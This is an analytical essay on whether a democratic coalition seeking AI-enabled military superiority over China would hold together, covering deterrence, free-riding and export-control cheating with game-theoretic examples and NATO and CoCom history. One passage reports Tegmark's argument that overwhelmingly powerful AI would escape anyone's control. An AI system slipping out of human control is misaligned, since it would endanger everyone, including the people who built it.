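# The stability of a democratic coalition seeking military superiority through AI

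## The proposal and what it would mean for the coalition to be stable

Since 2024 several AI company leaders and security analysts have argued that democracies should form a coalition, build the most capable AI before their autocratic rivals, mainly China, and turn that lead into military superiority. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, need vast amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run them. Firms in a handful of democracies make nearly all of the best chips and the machines that produce them. Proponents argue that states that shared this supply chain among themselves and closed it to others could slow everyone else down. A coalition here means any group of states that coordinate toward a shared aim, whether or not a treaty obliges them to defend one another. The United States, which has the most capable models and most of the compute,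 would lead it.

The proposal's supporters write at length about why democracies should want such a lead, but much less about whether the coalition would hold together while building it or what its rivals would do in the meantime.

### From "entente" to coalition

The best-known version is the "entente" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the idea, quotes the central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The coalition would first gain a clear advantage, which Amodei allows may be only temporary, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that back its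 strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest than fighting a superior opponent. The carrot is modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American initiative of 1953 that offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up military uses. Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

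Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, developed this sketch into something closer to a charter. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other "with AI and from adversaries' AI", which means together producing enough cyberdefences, drones and classified compute, and sharing intelligence. They would coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits inside the group and help one another through shocks to employment. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Membership would start with like-minded democracies and expand to less natural partners that meet the standards, ideally until the whole world has joined. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs.

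The sharing clause covers chips and equipment, but Amodei does not say whether members would get the leader's best models. The domestic safeguards include reforms he was still urging on the United States when he wrote, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, so the United States, as leader, would not yet have met the coalition's own standard.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund, had made a tougher case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which is about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects passages in which he proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. The coalition would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and the rivals would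 accept limits on who may build such systems. The Chinese government could accept this offer more easily than Amodei's 2024 offer, which ties the benefits to support for spreading democracy, but it would also have to believe that the coalition would keep its word after winning.

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, propose something narrower. Their coalition would find out what hostile states could do with the most advanced models and prepare countermeasures. They don't address how armed forces should use AI, and take no position on how near human-level AI is. A small core, expanded from the British and American AI safety institutes, would do the secret work. A wider group would bring in countries that supply compute, and the outermost group would be a forum for scientific exchange. They would welcome China into the suppliers' group if it set up its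 own safety institute, whereas Amodei would cut China off from the same supply chain. Yet they too want to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI, and their defensive work would include deliberately building models that could do terrible harm, to learn how to counter them. An outside intelligence service would have trouble telling that programme from an offensive one.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, a month before Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes two futures. In the one the company favours, American models are one to two years ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and this lead deters aggression and attracts more partners, who enlarge it further. In the other, loose export controls let China catch up. The company rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. That is a more modest picture than an eternal 1991, but a contest without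 an end requires members to keep making sacrifices and rivals to keep waiting indefinitely.

### Who makes the case, and what they stand to gain

Anthropic would profit from much of this. Tighter chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and the action it wants against distillation, or training a model on a better model's outputs, would protect its main product. The company also provides AI to defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied democracies. Amodei defends this policy in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) as a way to help democracies resist autocracies. Rival positions in the industry also serve commercial interests. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* notes that the head of OpenAI gains from global demand for American models, while Anthropic gains if being cautious and hard to copy keeps competitors out.

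Tegmark hints at a cruder motive, which is to avoid regulation by invoking a race. That suspicion fits the 2024 essay better than the 2026 one, in which Amodei asks for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, including his own company's.

The security analysts have institutional stakes. Philip Zelikow works at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. His co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, Jason Matheny, president of RAND, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as the Hoover Institution noted on publication. Think tanks like Hoover, Carnegie and RAND depend on advising governments. Amodei also thanks Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on drafts of his June 2026 essay, so agreement between the texts is weaker evidence than if they had been written independently.

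### An edge and a decisive advantage

Military superiority can mean two very different things. One is an ordinary military edge, even an enormous one like the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. With guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better sensors, the coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in a ground war of about a hundred hours. That edge worked against one opponent without nuclear weapons. It forced Iraq out of Kuwait, but it left Saddam Hussein in power and did not change the position of any other American rival.

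A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals, including nuclear powers, and that no rival can catch up later. The lead held by the victors of 1991 met neither condition.

Amadori and colleagues describe how AI might produce military superiority. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the side with the better systems improves them faster. It then uses those systems for weapons design and military production, until it can disable its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk to itself. The argument depends mostly on the claim about research. If two countries make the same progress a year apart, the leader has only a year to use each new capability before the follower has it too. The advantage becomes permanent only if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's AI speeds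 up the follower's, so that the delay grows from one year to two to five.

In the June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that the step from a better model to military domination is "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard grants that democracies need enough strength to deter attack, but asks why model quality should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. A design for a superior drone is little use to a country that cannot build it in quantity. Those who expect AI to bring military domination answer that it will run the factories too, so the disagreement becomes one about how fast robots and power plants can follow software. Among the experts whom Amadori and colleagues survey, a broad camp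 expects AI to replace much human labour without giving any one state the means to prevail over all the others.

Tegmark instead objects to the coalition's goal. He accepts that such systems would be overwhelmingly powerful but denies that anyone would control them, so the winner of the race would lose along with everyone else. This could happen even to a coalition that held together and deterred every attack.

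### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle to a decisive advantage. Russia and China can threaten to destroy cities even after losing a conventional war, so an attacker has to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads that can reach the attacker, and the attacker's first strike and missile defences together stop each one with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the rest. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the rival builds another 100, that chance falls to about 13 percent. Even if the probability of stopping each warhead is 99.9 percent, there is roughly a 10 percent chance that at least one of 100 gets through.

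Amodei considers the objection from the point of view of a democracy facing an autocracy with powerful AI. He suggests that such AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker hunting submarines would still have to destroy every one. Disabling the satellites would delay warning of an attack, but a submarine crew could still fire afterwards. Manipulating the operators and the chain of command is more dangerous to the defender, because one success could disable many weapons at once, and the independence assumed in the calculation above would no longer hold. All of this is conjecture about systems that nobody has built. Amodei concedes that the deterrent may well survive, but concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

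He adds that a working deterrent might not be enough. A government might hesitate to start a nuclear war over a drone swarm, even one capable of conquering it, and an attacker might count on that hesitation. Surveillance and propaganda might subdue a country without creating a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. These arguments are stronger than the ones about submarines because they don't require an extraordinary technical breakthrough. They support the claim that such capabilities would be a powerful means of coercion, but they do not show that their holder could safely disarm a nuclear state that believed its survival was at risk.

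### Why rivals' beliefs matter either way

Amodei's reasoning applies equally to China. A Chinese planner who cannot be sure that China's nuclear deterrent will hold against the coalition's AI can also conclude that the stakes are too high to take the risk. That planner may then consider preventive action, such as sabotage, cyberattack or war, to stop the coalition from becoming stronger.

A rough calculation shows that a rival could see reason to take preventive action even if it thinks an attack by the coalition is unlikely. Let *p* be the probability the rival assigns to the coalition gaining a decisive advantage and using it against the rival. Let *L* be the rival's loss if that happened, *s* the chance that preventive action would avert it, and *C* the rival's loss from acting, including from retaliation. Acting looks better than waiting when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L*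 is ten times *C* and *s* is 50 percent, acting looks better when *p* is above 20 percent. Because *p* is the rival's own estimate, this can hold even if AI cannot in fact deliver a decisive advantage.

Beliefs of this kind already circulate. Anthropic reports that the Chinese leadership assumes AI will shape the military balance, and that Chinese strategists see it as their way to catch up with and overtake the American military. American writers have drawn conclusions from such beliefs too. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* describes a paper in which Schmidt, one of the coalition-defence authors, and two colleagues propose a doctrine of "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Amodei notes in a footnote that differing assessments of the nuclear deterrent could be destabilising,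 a point that deserved more room in a text recommending military predominance.

### Alliance, wartime coalition or club

How a group of states holds together depends on what its members have promised one another, and three kinds of group offer different precedents. Members of a treaty alliance promise in peacetime to help defend each other. In NATO, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, although each member decides what help to send. A wartime coalition forms against a particular enemy and tends to dissolve when the fighting ends, as the coalition against Iraq did. A supply-chain club gives its members access to goods or technology that it withholds from outsiders. Its members must follow common export rules but are not obliged to fight.

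Amodei's coalition is mostly a club, in that its most concrete provisions concern chips and equipment and its main inducement is access. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes an economic case for such a club, without the military aim, on the grounds that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. It proposes that democracies pool their sites, power generation, capital and supply chains. The closest existing arrangement, the American-led Pax Silica framework, is non-binding, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026).

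The mutual-defence principle makes the proposal resemble an alliance, but Amodei specifies joint production and shared intelligence without saying what members must do if one of them is attacked. The word "entente" fits in this respect, since the Entente Cordiale of 1904 settled colonial disputes between Britain and France but contained no promise of mutual defence. The proposal also resembles a wartime coalition in its focus on a particular opponent, but it lacks the shared danger of fighting that keeps such coalitions together.

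The coalition would seek military superiority, while its members would take on only the obligations of a trade arrangement. Governments could therefore join quickly, and no parliament would have to vote on going to war for Taiwan. But a member could become a target because of what the coalition is building, with no guarantee that the others would defend it. Members would also have to trust the United States as leader. A critic in Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and points to Washington's own recent use of force.

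### Three tests of stability

A stable coalition has to pass three tests. They concern its members, its rivals and the passage of time.

In a stable coalition, **no member would gain by leaving or cheating**, where cheating means staying in while quietly breaking the rules. Amodei's formula of making membership attractive and exclusion damaging discourages leaving. It does much less to discourage cheating, because a member that secretly sells equipment to China, or leaves others to pay for defence, keeps the benefits of membership. Deterring cheating requires a way to detect it and a credible penalty, and his outline includes neither.

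**No rival gains by attacking.** Attacks include sabotage and cyberattacks as well as war. Given what it believes about the coalition's strength and intentions, a rival must expect waiting to turn out no worse than attacking, even if it dislikes the coalition. The coalition can make an attack likely to fail and harmful to the attacker, or it can make the future without an attack tolerable for the rival.

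To be stable, the coalition must meet both conditions throughout the transition period. This period begins when rivals recognise that the coalition may gain military superiority, and ends when the coalition secures that superiority or loses it. A single failure can be enough to end the coalition's stability. If the chance of a serious breach, from inside or outside, is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in five years is about 23 percent.

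The danger also shifts from members to rivals as the lead grows. While the lead is small, rivals have little to fear, but members have little to lose by selling to both sides. Later, access to the leader's AI may be worth so much that no member would risk losing it, but by then a rival that expects to be at the coalition's mercy has its strongest reason to act. In Anthropic's favoured scenario, the lead and the coalition strengthen each other, which would help keep members loyal but give rivals more reason to act.

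## Who pays for the lead: free-riding among members

A member can weaken the coalition without leaving it or breaking a rule by free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that other members produce while contributing less than its share. American presidents have accused NATO allies of free-riding since at least 1963, when John F. Kennedy said the United States could not keep paying for Europe's protection while its allies paid less than their fair share. If only the leader pays for an AI lead, the lead may be smaller than the members need, and the leader may start charging the others for it.

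### Why the largest member pays most

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives the standard explanation of why NATO's large members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than its small ones. It attributes the difference to national self-interest rather than American moral superiority. The paper treats security as a public good, which an alliance cannot withhold from any member and which one member can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Once NATO was defending Germany and France, defending Belgium behind them cost almost nothing extra, whether or not Belgium paid.

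In a small example based on their simplest case, three members share the benefit of the coalition's total effort, *G*. Member *i* values that effort at *v*ᵢ ln(*G*) and pays for its own contribution, *g*ᵢ, so its net benefit is *v*ᵢ ln(*G*) − *g*ᵢ. The logarithm makes each further unit of effort worth less than the last. The next small unit is worth *v*ᵢ/*G* to member *i* and costs 1. Suppose *v* is 10 for the leader, 3 for a medium-sized ally and 2 for a small one.

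Outside any coalition, each country would spend until the next unit was worth what it cost, so that *v*ᵢ/*G* = 1. The leader would buy 10 units, the middling ally 3 and the small ally 2. If they formed a coalition and kept spending the same amounts, the total would be 15, and the last unit would be worth only 0.67 to the leader (10/15), 0.20 to the middling ally and 0.13 to the small one. Each unit would still cost its buyer 1, so all three would cut back. The leader would stop cutting once the total had fallen to 10, where the last unit is again worth 1 to it. At that level the allies value another unit at only 0.30 and 0.20, so they would contribute nothing. The leader would supply all 10 units, and no country would gain by changing its contribution.

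The leader pays for everything and gets two-thirds of the benefit. The total of 10 is also too small. Each further unit benefits all three members, so they should keep adding units until the combined value of one more equals its cost. This happens when (10 + 3 + 2)/*G* = 1, which gives *G* = 15. A gift from one ally would not raise the total, because if the middling ally contributed 1, the leader would cut its own contribution to 9.

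Olson and Zeckhauser's arrangement would close the gap by having members split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what each gains from it. The leader would pay 67 percent and the allies 20 and 13 percent. At those prices all three want a total of 15 units and are better off than before, though the leader still pays for 13.3 of the 15.

A stricter rule, which goes back to the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, makes members pay for the whole effort in proportion to their benefit, so they pay 10, 3 and 2. Rens van Dam of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies has used this rule to divide the cost of European defence, with closeness to Moscow as a measure of how much each country values protection. Van Dam acknowledges that it is difficult to learn what members really want. The middling ally would have good reason to understate its *v*, because paying 3 leaves it worse off than free-riding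 did.

Real alliances are less lopsided than the example, partly because defence spending leaves less for everything else a country wants, so the leader stops spending sooner and the allies contribute something. The imbalance may disappear in all-out war. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation increased the allied strength it could rely on. An AI coalition would build its lead in peacetime, when members are more tempted to leave the effort to the leader.

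### Which parts of an AI lead are public goods

Deterrence comes closest to the model's assumption. If the coalition's lead kept China from attacking any member, Portugal would be safer whether or not it had paid.

Much military spending yields joint products, meaning that the same money buys both a shared benefit and a private one. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, summarise an argument by the economist Todd Sandler and others that weapons which deter an enemy protect every ally, while weapons which limit damage mainly protect the country that owns them. The larger the private benefit, the more each member has to spend on its own defence. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from this that allies who distrust one another may end up with larger forces, because each is also arming for its own purposes.

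Investment in AI is a very large joint product, meaning that the same spending yields both commercial and military benefits. American companies train frontier models mainly to sell them, and any military lead is partly a by-product. The United States would therefore supply much of the effort even without allies, and customers in allied countries help pay for it through subscriptions and cloud contracts.

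A club good is something members can share without using it up and can deny to outsiders. Access to a trained model is close to a club good because the developer can cut off a customer and an extra copy costs little. But running each copy takes chips, and when compute is short, one ministry's use leaves less for another, so access is no longer a club good.

The model also adds contributions together, as if two half-sized efforts equalled one whole. But training the leading AI model is what economists call a best-shot good, where only the largest single effort counts. If the leader spends 10 on its model and the middling ally spends 3 on a separate one, the coalition's best model is no better for the extra 3. The ally could do more for the lead by paying towards the leader's model or supplying something the leader lacks, so an ally is not free-riding merely because it trains no frontier model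 of its own.

Guarding secrets is a weakest-link good, because a spy who wants a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, will steal them from whichever member protects them worst. Take the same three values of *v*, but let the level of protection equal the smallest of the three efforts. The small ally stops at 2, so anything the others spend beyond that is wasted, although an effort of 5 from each would be best for the group. Starting from 2, a further unit of protection in all three countries costs 3 and is worth 5 to the leader alone, so the leader gains even if it pays for everyone. Brookings' *How to actually share America’s defense burden with allies* (2026) uses similar reasoning to propose a temporary surge of American help to secure allies' ports, power supplies and networks, since a failure at one of these points could stop a whole coalition's forces from arriving.

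### Access as an inducement and a threat

A leader that can refuse access can offer it as a reward for contributing. Barbara Elias examined 144 American requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, and found that the allies were likely to free-ride 45 percent of the time. Their free-riding depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit.

Threats to exclude a member of a defensive alliance are hard to make credible. Olson and Zeckhauser note that a large power gives up its best bargaining weapon when it signs the treaty, and that if it abandoned an ally and the ally fell to the enemy, the enemy would be stronger. A threat to withhold the newest model from an ally is more credible because the penalty is milder.

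The same power lets the leader charge far more than a fair share. If shut out, the middling ally would pay for 3 units itself and have a net benefit of 3 ln(3) − 3, about 0.3. Access to the coalition's 15 units is worth 3 ln(15) to it, about 8.1, so it would pay up to 7.8 to keep that access, though its share by benefit is 3. The small ally, facing the same choice alone, would pay up to 6.0.

| Arrangement | Total effort | Leader, middling ally and small ally pay | Their net benefits |
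|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 10 | 10, 0, 0 | 13.0, 6.9, 4.6 |
| Members split the cost of extra units | 15 | 13.3, 1.0, 0.7 | 13.7, 7.1, 4.7 |
| Members pay in proportion to benefit | 15 | 10, 3, 2 | 17.1, 5.1, 3.4 |
| Leader excludes anyone who refuses its price | 15 | 1.1, 7.8, 6.0 | 25.9, 0.3, −0.6 |

The bottom row is an extreme case, because it assumes that the leader can exclude allies from the whole benefit, including deterrence, and can make each of them a separate final offer. But leaders do use dependence to extract favours that have little to do with defence. *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing* (Blankenship 2024) recounts how the United States threatened to withdraw troops during the 1960s and 1970s to make West Germany import American arms. Research from the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026 describes Washington's current treatment of its NATO allies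 as "extractive transactionalism". If an American government could also withdraw access to frontier models, it would have another way to put pressure on allies.

### What NATO's record shows

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, at a time when it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

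The correlation later weakened, and Plümper and Neumayer cite estimates of 0.32 for 1960 and 0.10 for 1975. They also argue that it never measured free-riding, because the United States keeps forces around the world for its own reasons and would outspend Denmark even if NATO did not exist.

Their own test uses changes in spending rather than levels. For 12 allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how strongly each one's military spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when the Soviet Union was outpacing the United States. An ally that fully matched either kind of growth would score 1, and they counted anything less as free-riding. West Germany scored about 0.6 and Britain about −0.4, meaning British spending tended to move the other way. Only Portugal scored above 1, although a further check left it unclear whether West Germany was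 free-riding. This standard is demanding, because an ally that already had adequate forces would fail it by keeping its spending steady.

Small allies did not free-ride more than medium-sized ones. Excluding Portugal, the correlation between free-riding and size was close to zero, but allies that bordered the Warsaw Pact or lay within 150 miles of it by sea free-rode much less. Alley (2021), which looked at other alliances, also concludes that free-riding based on economic weight is unusual, perhaps because security is only partly a public good or because allies bargain over contributions. The study covered 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, according to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*.

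Low defence spending may also have been part of a deal. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that European allies struck a grand bargain with the United States during the Cold War, under which they did not acquire their own nuclear weapons. On this view, their restraint was a contribution that defence budgets don't measure.

Fear of the enemy explains more of this record than size does, and that remains true today. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland will each spend more than 4.5 percent of GDP on defence in 2026, while Spain rejects NATO's new target. The overall imbalance is modest. Airforce Technology, citing NATO's report for 2025, puts the American share at 52 percent of the allies' combined GDP and 60 percent of their defence spending, and some of the American spending pays for forces in Asia. Europe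 and Canada's share of defence spending was 30.3 percent in 2021 and is forecast to reach 42.7 percent in 2026.

For an AI coalition aimed at China, this suggests that Japan would contribute more readily than Portugal. But fear of China varies even among its neighbours. *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma in U.S. Alliances* (Blankenship, 2024) explains their reluctance to break openly with Beijing partly by trade, since China is the largest trading partner of nearly every country in the region.

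### Pledges, pressure and dependence

A public promise may raise contributions even when nobody can enforce it. At the 2014 Wales summit, NATO members agreed to aim to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. Becker (2024), in *Pledge and Forget?*, compared Denmark and Norway with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside the alliance, and concluded that the pledge had raised spending, particularly on new equipment. Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck (2025) also say the allies have largely complied.

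The timing suggests that Russia did more than the pledge to raise allies' spending. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* records that three allies met the 2 percent target in 2014 and seven in 2022. ICDS gives a revised figure of 28 for 2025. The count therefore rose by four in the first eight years of the pledge and by 21 in the three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These counts understate the pledge's effect because they miss increases that stopped short of 2 percent, but a coalition should not expect a pledge to raise spending as much as a visible threat does.

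A pledge also needs a clear definition of what counts towards it. In 2025 NATO allies promised to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on core defence and another 1.5 percent on related items by 2035. Perot (2025) warns that the scope of these targets is partly unclear and that enforcement will be weak. Members of an AI coalition could argue even longer about whether to count a subsidised data centre, a university's chips or a company's cloud contract.

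Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) found in *Transatlantic Shakedown* that negative presidential language about allies' spending was at best ineffective and might even reduce contributions in the long run. Blankenship reports that threats of abandonment can work, particularly when the leading state also promises to defend allies who pay. Richard Nixon used this approach in the 1970s, telling European governments that he was committed to NATO but that Congress might force him to bring troops home.

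Getting allies to contribute more creates a second problem, which Blankenship calls the burden-sharing dilemma. In return for American protection, allies provide bases, support sanctions and back American foreign policy. An ally that can defend itself has less reason to do these things. France, which had strong forces of its own and was a safe distance from the Warsaw Pact, left NATO's military command in the 1960s and put pressure on the dollar by exchanging its reserves for gold. American officials have called for a more self-reliant Europe since the 1950s but have repeatedly wavered when faced with concrete plans for one.

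The dilemma would be sharper in AI because the leading model is a best-shot good, meaning that the coalition's capability depends on its best model rather than on the sum of its members' efforts. Buying tanks makes Germany more independent but also strengthens NATO, whereas paying for a frontier model that trails the American one would make Germany more independent without improving the coalition's best model. The leader would have little military reason to encourage such a project and a political reason to discourage it. The ally would see the project as insurance against a leader that might demand more for access to its model.

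### What members contribute to AI

In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in Washington that NATO and Five Eyes partners lacked America's resources, experience and scale. The Five Eyes are an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) reports his remarks and says the Pentagon had committed roughly $800 million through contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Stanley's office is helping allies avoid its own early mistakes. The article says that allies who learn military AI from the Pentagon are likely to end up with the same suppliers and technical choices, and so become more dependent.

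Money explains only part of the gap. The Next Web asserts, without giving figures, that no European defence ministry has an AI budget on the scale of $800 million. But that is only about a tenth of one percent of annual US defence spending, and Europe and Canada together could match it with about 0.13 percent of their own defence budgets. They have far less compute, though, and no domestic frontier companies comparable to the American ones to spend the money on. Some of Stanley's complaint is therefore about allies' ability rather than their willingness, and a pledge to spend more would not fix it quickly. Ukraine, with far smaller resources than the Five Eyes countries, has shown that cheap autonomous weapons can matter a great deal if their makers adapt them every few weeks.

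NATO's spending tables do not yet show how members share the burden of military AI, because they divide defence spending into four broad categories and AI is not one of them. AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States that includes work on military AI, gives a rough idea of the imbalance. The United States accounted for about 88 percent of AUKUS members' total defence spending in 2025, according to CSIS's *U.S. and Allied Burden Sharing*. American companies also own most of the coalition's compute, but they bought it with investors' and customers' money, so not all of it counts as an American sacrifice for the common defence.

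Some allies look like free-riders only because they contribute in a different way. The Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwanese factories make most of the most advanced processors, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. Without these products, American companies could not train their models at close to the present scale.

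Selling a product at a profit is not in itself a contribution to an alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser make this point about military bases. If countries merely trade sites, each receives a private benefit, and enemies could make the same kind of deal. By that standard, ASML's lost sales to China count as burden-sharing, but its sales to chipmakers in friendly countries do not. Suppose a country with a GDP of $1 trillion forbids exports that would have earned $4 billion in profit. It gives up 0.4 percent of GDP for the coalition, none of which appears in its defence budget, and it also risks Chinese retaliation. A government that quietly allows some of those exports is free-riding on other members' restraint.

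A country that hosts data centres for the coalition may earn rent and tax revenue, but its residents may pay more for electricity, and the buildings could become targets. If the host is also guaranteed some of the compute, it has made a good commercial deal and may owe the coalition more. If the leader keeps all the compute, the host is carrying part of the leader's burden.

Suppliers also have bargaining power that the worked example leaves out. In that example, an excluded ally can offer only money, which the leader can do without. But a country whose machines or chips the leader cannot replace can threaten to withhold them if it is excluded. CSIS argues that burden-sharing is now mainly about collective industrial capacity. By that measure, the Netherlands or South Korea could have a stronger claim to the leader's AI models than a country that spends more on its army but supplies nothing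 the models need.

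## Keeping chips and models from rivals: cheating on technology denial

Technology denial is a joint refusal to sell or pass on chips, chipmaking equipment or models to a rival. Like a cartel, it gives each member a reason to cheat. When oil producers agree to pump less, the price rises, and each can earn more by secretly pumping extra. When the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines refuse to sell to China, Chinese buyers will pay more for whatever they can still get. A country that sells anyway earns the higher price, while the others' refusal still slows China down.

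In one way, technology denial is harder to sustain than an oil cartel. Oil producers that keep to their quotas make more money as a group, while companies that withhold chips and models from a rival lose money. The benefit of denial is a weaker rival, and it goes to whole countries, including any that cheated.

### When holding back pays

Suppose two countries make machines that the rival needs, and every year each country either sells them or holds back. If both hold back, the rival stays weak and each country gets a payoff of *R* = 3. If both sell, they split the business but face a stronger rival, so each gets *P* = 1. If only one sells, it gets *T* = 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a country gets more in any single year by selling, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore sell and get 1, though both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's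 dilemma.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose each country holds back until it catches the other selling, and then sells every year from then on. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Holding back forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* every year afterwards, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

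δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. For a government with a discount factor of 0.9, well above the threshold, holding back is worth 30 and cheating only 14.

That calculation assumes that the contest never ends. If it instead has a chance *h* of ending each year, either because the coalition has won or because China no longer needs foreign machines, next year's payoffs count only if the contest is still going. The effective discount factor therefore falls to δ(1 − *h*). If δ is 0.9 and *h* is 0.5, the effective discount factor is 0.45. Cheating is then worth about 5.8 and holding back about 5.5, so cooperation fails. Members who think that victory is close have less reason to fear later punishment.

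But the calculation also assumes that members get nothing when the contest ends, whereas the coalition's supporters promise them large rewards. Suppose every member not yet caught cheating receives a reward worth *W* at the end, such as access to the leader's AI. If the others always discover cheating before they share out the rewards, a *W* of 0.44 is enough to restore cooperation in the example. If a sale in the final year stays secret until afterwards, *W* has to be about 1, still only a third of the value of one year of joint restraint. Members can therefore sustain denial in a contest that ends, as long as they believe they will receive the reward.

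Suppliers may have reasons to cheat. If the coalition wins only one time in four, and the contest otherwise ends with China making its own machines, the reward for winning has to be about 4 to deter them. The leader might also break its promise to share. And if the reward is protection from attack, the coalition may be unable to withhold it from a cheat. Even if a cheat would still be protected, a supplier whose sales could decide the outcome has a reason not to sell. If a year of selling brings it an extra 2 but lowers the coalition's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, it loses overall if winning is worth more than 20 to it. The Dutch machine maker ASML could be such a supplier, but a middleman with a few hundred chips is too small to affect the outcome.

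Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the other members have a certain chance of catching a cheat each year, and the cheat keeps selling and earns the temptation payoff *T* until caught. If there is no reward at the end and *e* is the effective discount factor, holding back is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of detection is at least (1 − *e*)(*T* − *R*) / (*e*(*R* − *P*)). The table applies this formula to the same payoffs, with δ at 0.9.

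| Chance that the contest ends each year | Effective discount factor | Lowest yearly chance of detection that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 23% |
| 25% | 0.675 | 48% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.45 | Even certain detection fails |

A coalition can tolerate poor enforcement in a slow contest, but it needs to catch most cheating quickly if it expects a result within a few years.

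### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

For more than four decades, the Western allies jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The committee met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. By the end it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses, and each member enforced the lists through its own laws.

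Decisions had to be unanimous. To add a product to a list, the United States had to persuade even the member most eager to sell it, so the lists were shorter than Washington wanted. Once a product was on a list, though, any member could veto its removal or an exception allowing another member to make a particular sale.

Exceptions helped keep reluctant members in, because they could openly request sales they might otherwise have made in secret. Exceptions also weakened the embargo. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States asked for more of them than any other member, which made it harder for American officials to lecture Europeans about theirs. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington stopped seeking exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union and pressed its allies to do the same.

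CoCom also survived open defection. During the Korean War its members had restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain announced that it would drop the extra restrictions, and most other members soon followed, while the United States kept its own embargo. The members kept the rest of the system because a weaker embargo was still worth more to them than none, whereas in the model above one defection ends all cooperation.

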